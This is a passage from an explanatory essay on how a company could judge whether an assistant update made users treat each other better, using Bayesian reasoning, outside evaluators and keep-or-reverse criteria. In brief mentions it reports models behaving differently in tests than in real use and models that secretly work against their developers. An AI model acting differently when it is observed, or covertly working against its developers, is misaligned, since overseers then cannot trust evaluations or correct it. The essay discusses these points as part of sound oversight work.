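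The verdict also depends on how countries are weighted. In the earlier example, the average effect is +5 points if every user counts equally but only +2 if the two groups of countries count equally. Anyone who requires that no country end up worse off would reject the worldwide release. The company could release the update only where it helps, but people elsewhere would then keep an assistant that takes their side. A national average can also hide worse outcomes for a minority, just as a world average can hide worse outcomes for a country.

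### Improvement, pleasing or persuasion

The same results can have different causes. Users may have come to see more clearly what they owe each other (improvement). The new version may simply be nicer to talk to (pleasing), or it may get people to apologise whether or not they should (persuasion). Bayes' rule shows how much a set of findings should change the probability someone assigns to each explanation.

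In this invented example, each explanation starts with a probability of one third. The first three rows show likelihoods, the probability of each finding if the explanation at the top of the column is true.

| Finding | Improvement | Pleasing | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rises | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Repair by users at fault rises | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Apologies by wronged users do not rise | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
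| Product | 0.224 | 0.081 | 0.072 |
| Probability after all the findings | 59% | 21% | 19% |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, each final probability is the column's product divided by the sum of the three products, 0.377. If the company knew only that approval had risen, it would divide 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 by their sum, 1.9, and get 21% for improvement, 47% for pleasing and 32% for persuasion. A rise in approval is therefore a reason to suspect that the update merely pleased people. Adding the rise in repair puts persuasion ahead, at 49% against 38% for improvement. Improvement leads only after the researchers learn that wronged users did not start apologising.

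That last step depends on the figure of 0.2, which is based on the assumption that a persuasive assistant would usually talk some wronged users into apologising. But if the assistant is nearly always right about who was at fault, users who obey it will apologise only when they should. Someone who expects this might replace 0.2 with 0.8. The three probabilities then become 38%, 14% and 49%, and persuasion is again the most likely, although the trial's results haven't changed.

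The company can replace some of this guesswork with evidence. Its audit of the new version shows how often the assistant blames people who were wronged, which helps in choosing between 0.2 and 0.8. Results from the two weeks without AI advice would help more, because the assistant's persuasion should have less effect when people aren't getting its advice. Suppose repair is also higher in those weeks, and the likelihood of that result is 0.5 if the change was an improvement and 0.1 under each of the other explanations. The probability of improvement then rises to 75%, even with the figure of 0.8.

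Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the findings are independent given each explanation. Suppose the company also reports that more users would recommend the new version. This nearly duplicates the rise in approval, but counting it as a separate finding with the same likelihoods would cut the probability of improvement from 59% to 44%. The explanations can also overlap, since an update may teach some users and merely persuade others. The percentages summarise somebody's judgment, so several people, including sceptics, should write down their likelihoods before they see the results.

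### Who can check the result

Outsiders can't check most of this alone, because only the developer knows which version each account had on each date, what people said to it and who stopped using it. The developer also sees how its models behave in real use, which can differ from their behaviour in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often adjust to what a test appears to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so someone who has only test results may misjudge how they behave for users.

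The developer doesn't know whether the brother phoned his sister, whether she believed him, or what a rival assistant told him the next day. University researchers could ask both siblings without the developer's permission, but they couldn't randomly assign the brother a version of the assistant, and they would have trouble finding out which one he had.

EU law will soon give researchers some help. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being. It must also pay for a yearly outside audit, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

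*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two relevant provisions on data access. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks or assess what the company does about them. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this provision to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) entitles other researchers to data publicly accessible on the service's interface, but that data probably won't help much in studying private conversations about family quarrels.

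The law may not cover those conversations. The Commission designated ChatGPT because it can search the web, and its search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but the brother's conversation about his sister doesn't need search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the question is unsettled. A researcher would also have to present unkindness between siblings as a systemic risk, and the nearest item on the Commission's list is mental well-being. Even a successful request produces only data the company already has and doesn't oblige it to run a randomised trial.

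In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models and training methods are aligned, meaning that the models behave as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

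Anthropic has done more to carry this out. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and one of them, Accenture, may not be fully independent. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group.

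OpenAI named four outside assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Transluce, expects to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and intends to return in 2027 with broader access.

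Critics think this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not met the promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

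More access of the same kind wouldn't answer the question about the candour update, because none of the announced work covers whether a change in an assistant's values made people treat each other better or worse. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what each assessor will examine, and all of it concerns models, training or tests. At Anthropic, even METR can't access customer data, though a study of repair could ask participants to share their own.

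The arrangements could still serve as a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from another of OpenAI's assessors, proposes that a developer state a safety claim and that evaluators try to verify or refute it and publish the result. The proposal concerns models that secretly work against their developers, but the same procedure would suit a preregistered claim about repair. An outside team would hold the list of who had which version, contact users and counterparts with their consent, and publish its analysis whatever it found. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised data for its study of how people discuss mental health with their assistants, which suggests that companies will share some information about users for such work.

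### Keeping, reversing or testing further

The company should **keep** the update as a moral improvement if all of the following hold:

1. Counterparts confirm the rise in repair, and the preregistered claim succeeds after one month and after twelve.
2. In none of the groups named in advance does the interval for repair or unwarranted apologies lie wholly on the wrong side of its limit.
3. The new version gives no more dangerous answers than the old one in simulated hard cases, and reviewers have found no pattern of serious harm among real users.
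4. The net benefit stays positive under the weights that each group chose beforehand.
5. An outside team with access to the assignments and the raw data reaches the same result.

The company should reverse the update if the preregistered claim is refuted or if there is credible evidence of serious harm. It shouldn't wait for the evidence of harm to reach statistical significance. Suppose five people return to violent partners after advice from the new version, and nobody in an equally large group does so with the old one. If the versions were equally safe, five cases would split this unevenly about one time in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The company should still stop the rollout and read the conversations, with permission. If the harm is confined to one country or one kind of conversation, it can restore the old behaviour there first.

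Everything else calls for **further testing**, with the holdback still in place. How sure the company has to be before it stops testing depends on what a mistake would cost. If keeping a real improvement does good *G* and keeping a false one does harm *L*, keeping the update is the better bet when the probability of improvement exceeds

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a false improvement does as much harm as a real one does good, the threshold is 50%, and the 59% from the Bayesian example would be enough. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold is 67%, and the company should keep testing.

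Testing needs an end date, because otherwise a company could keep an unproven update indefinitely by calling it an experiment. If the result is still undecided on that date and there is no sign of harm, the company may have other reasons to keep the new version. It might think, for example, that an assistant ought to be honest with the brother even if he never calls his sister. The company should then defend the update as more honest and withdraw the claim that the update made people behave better.
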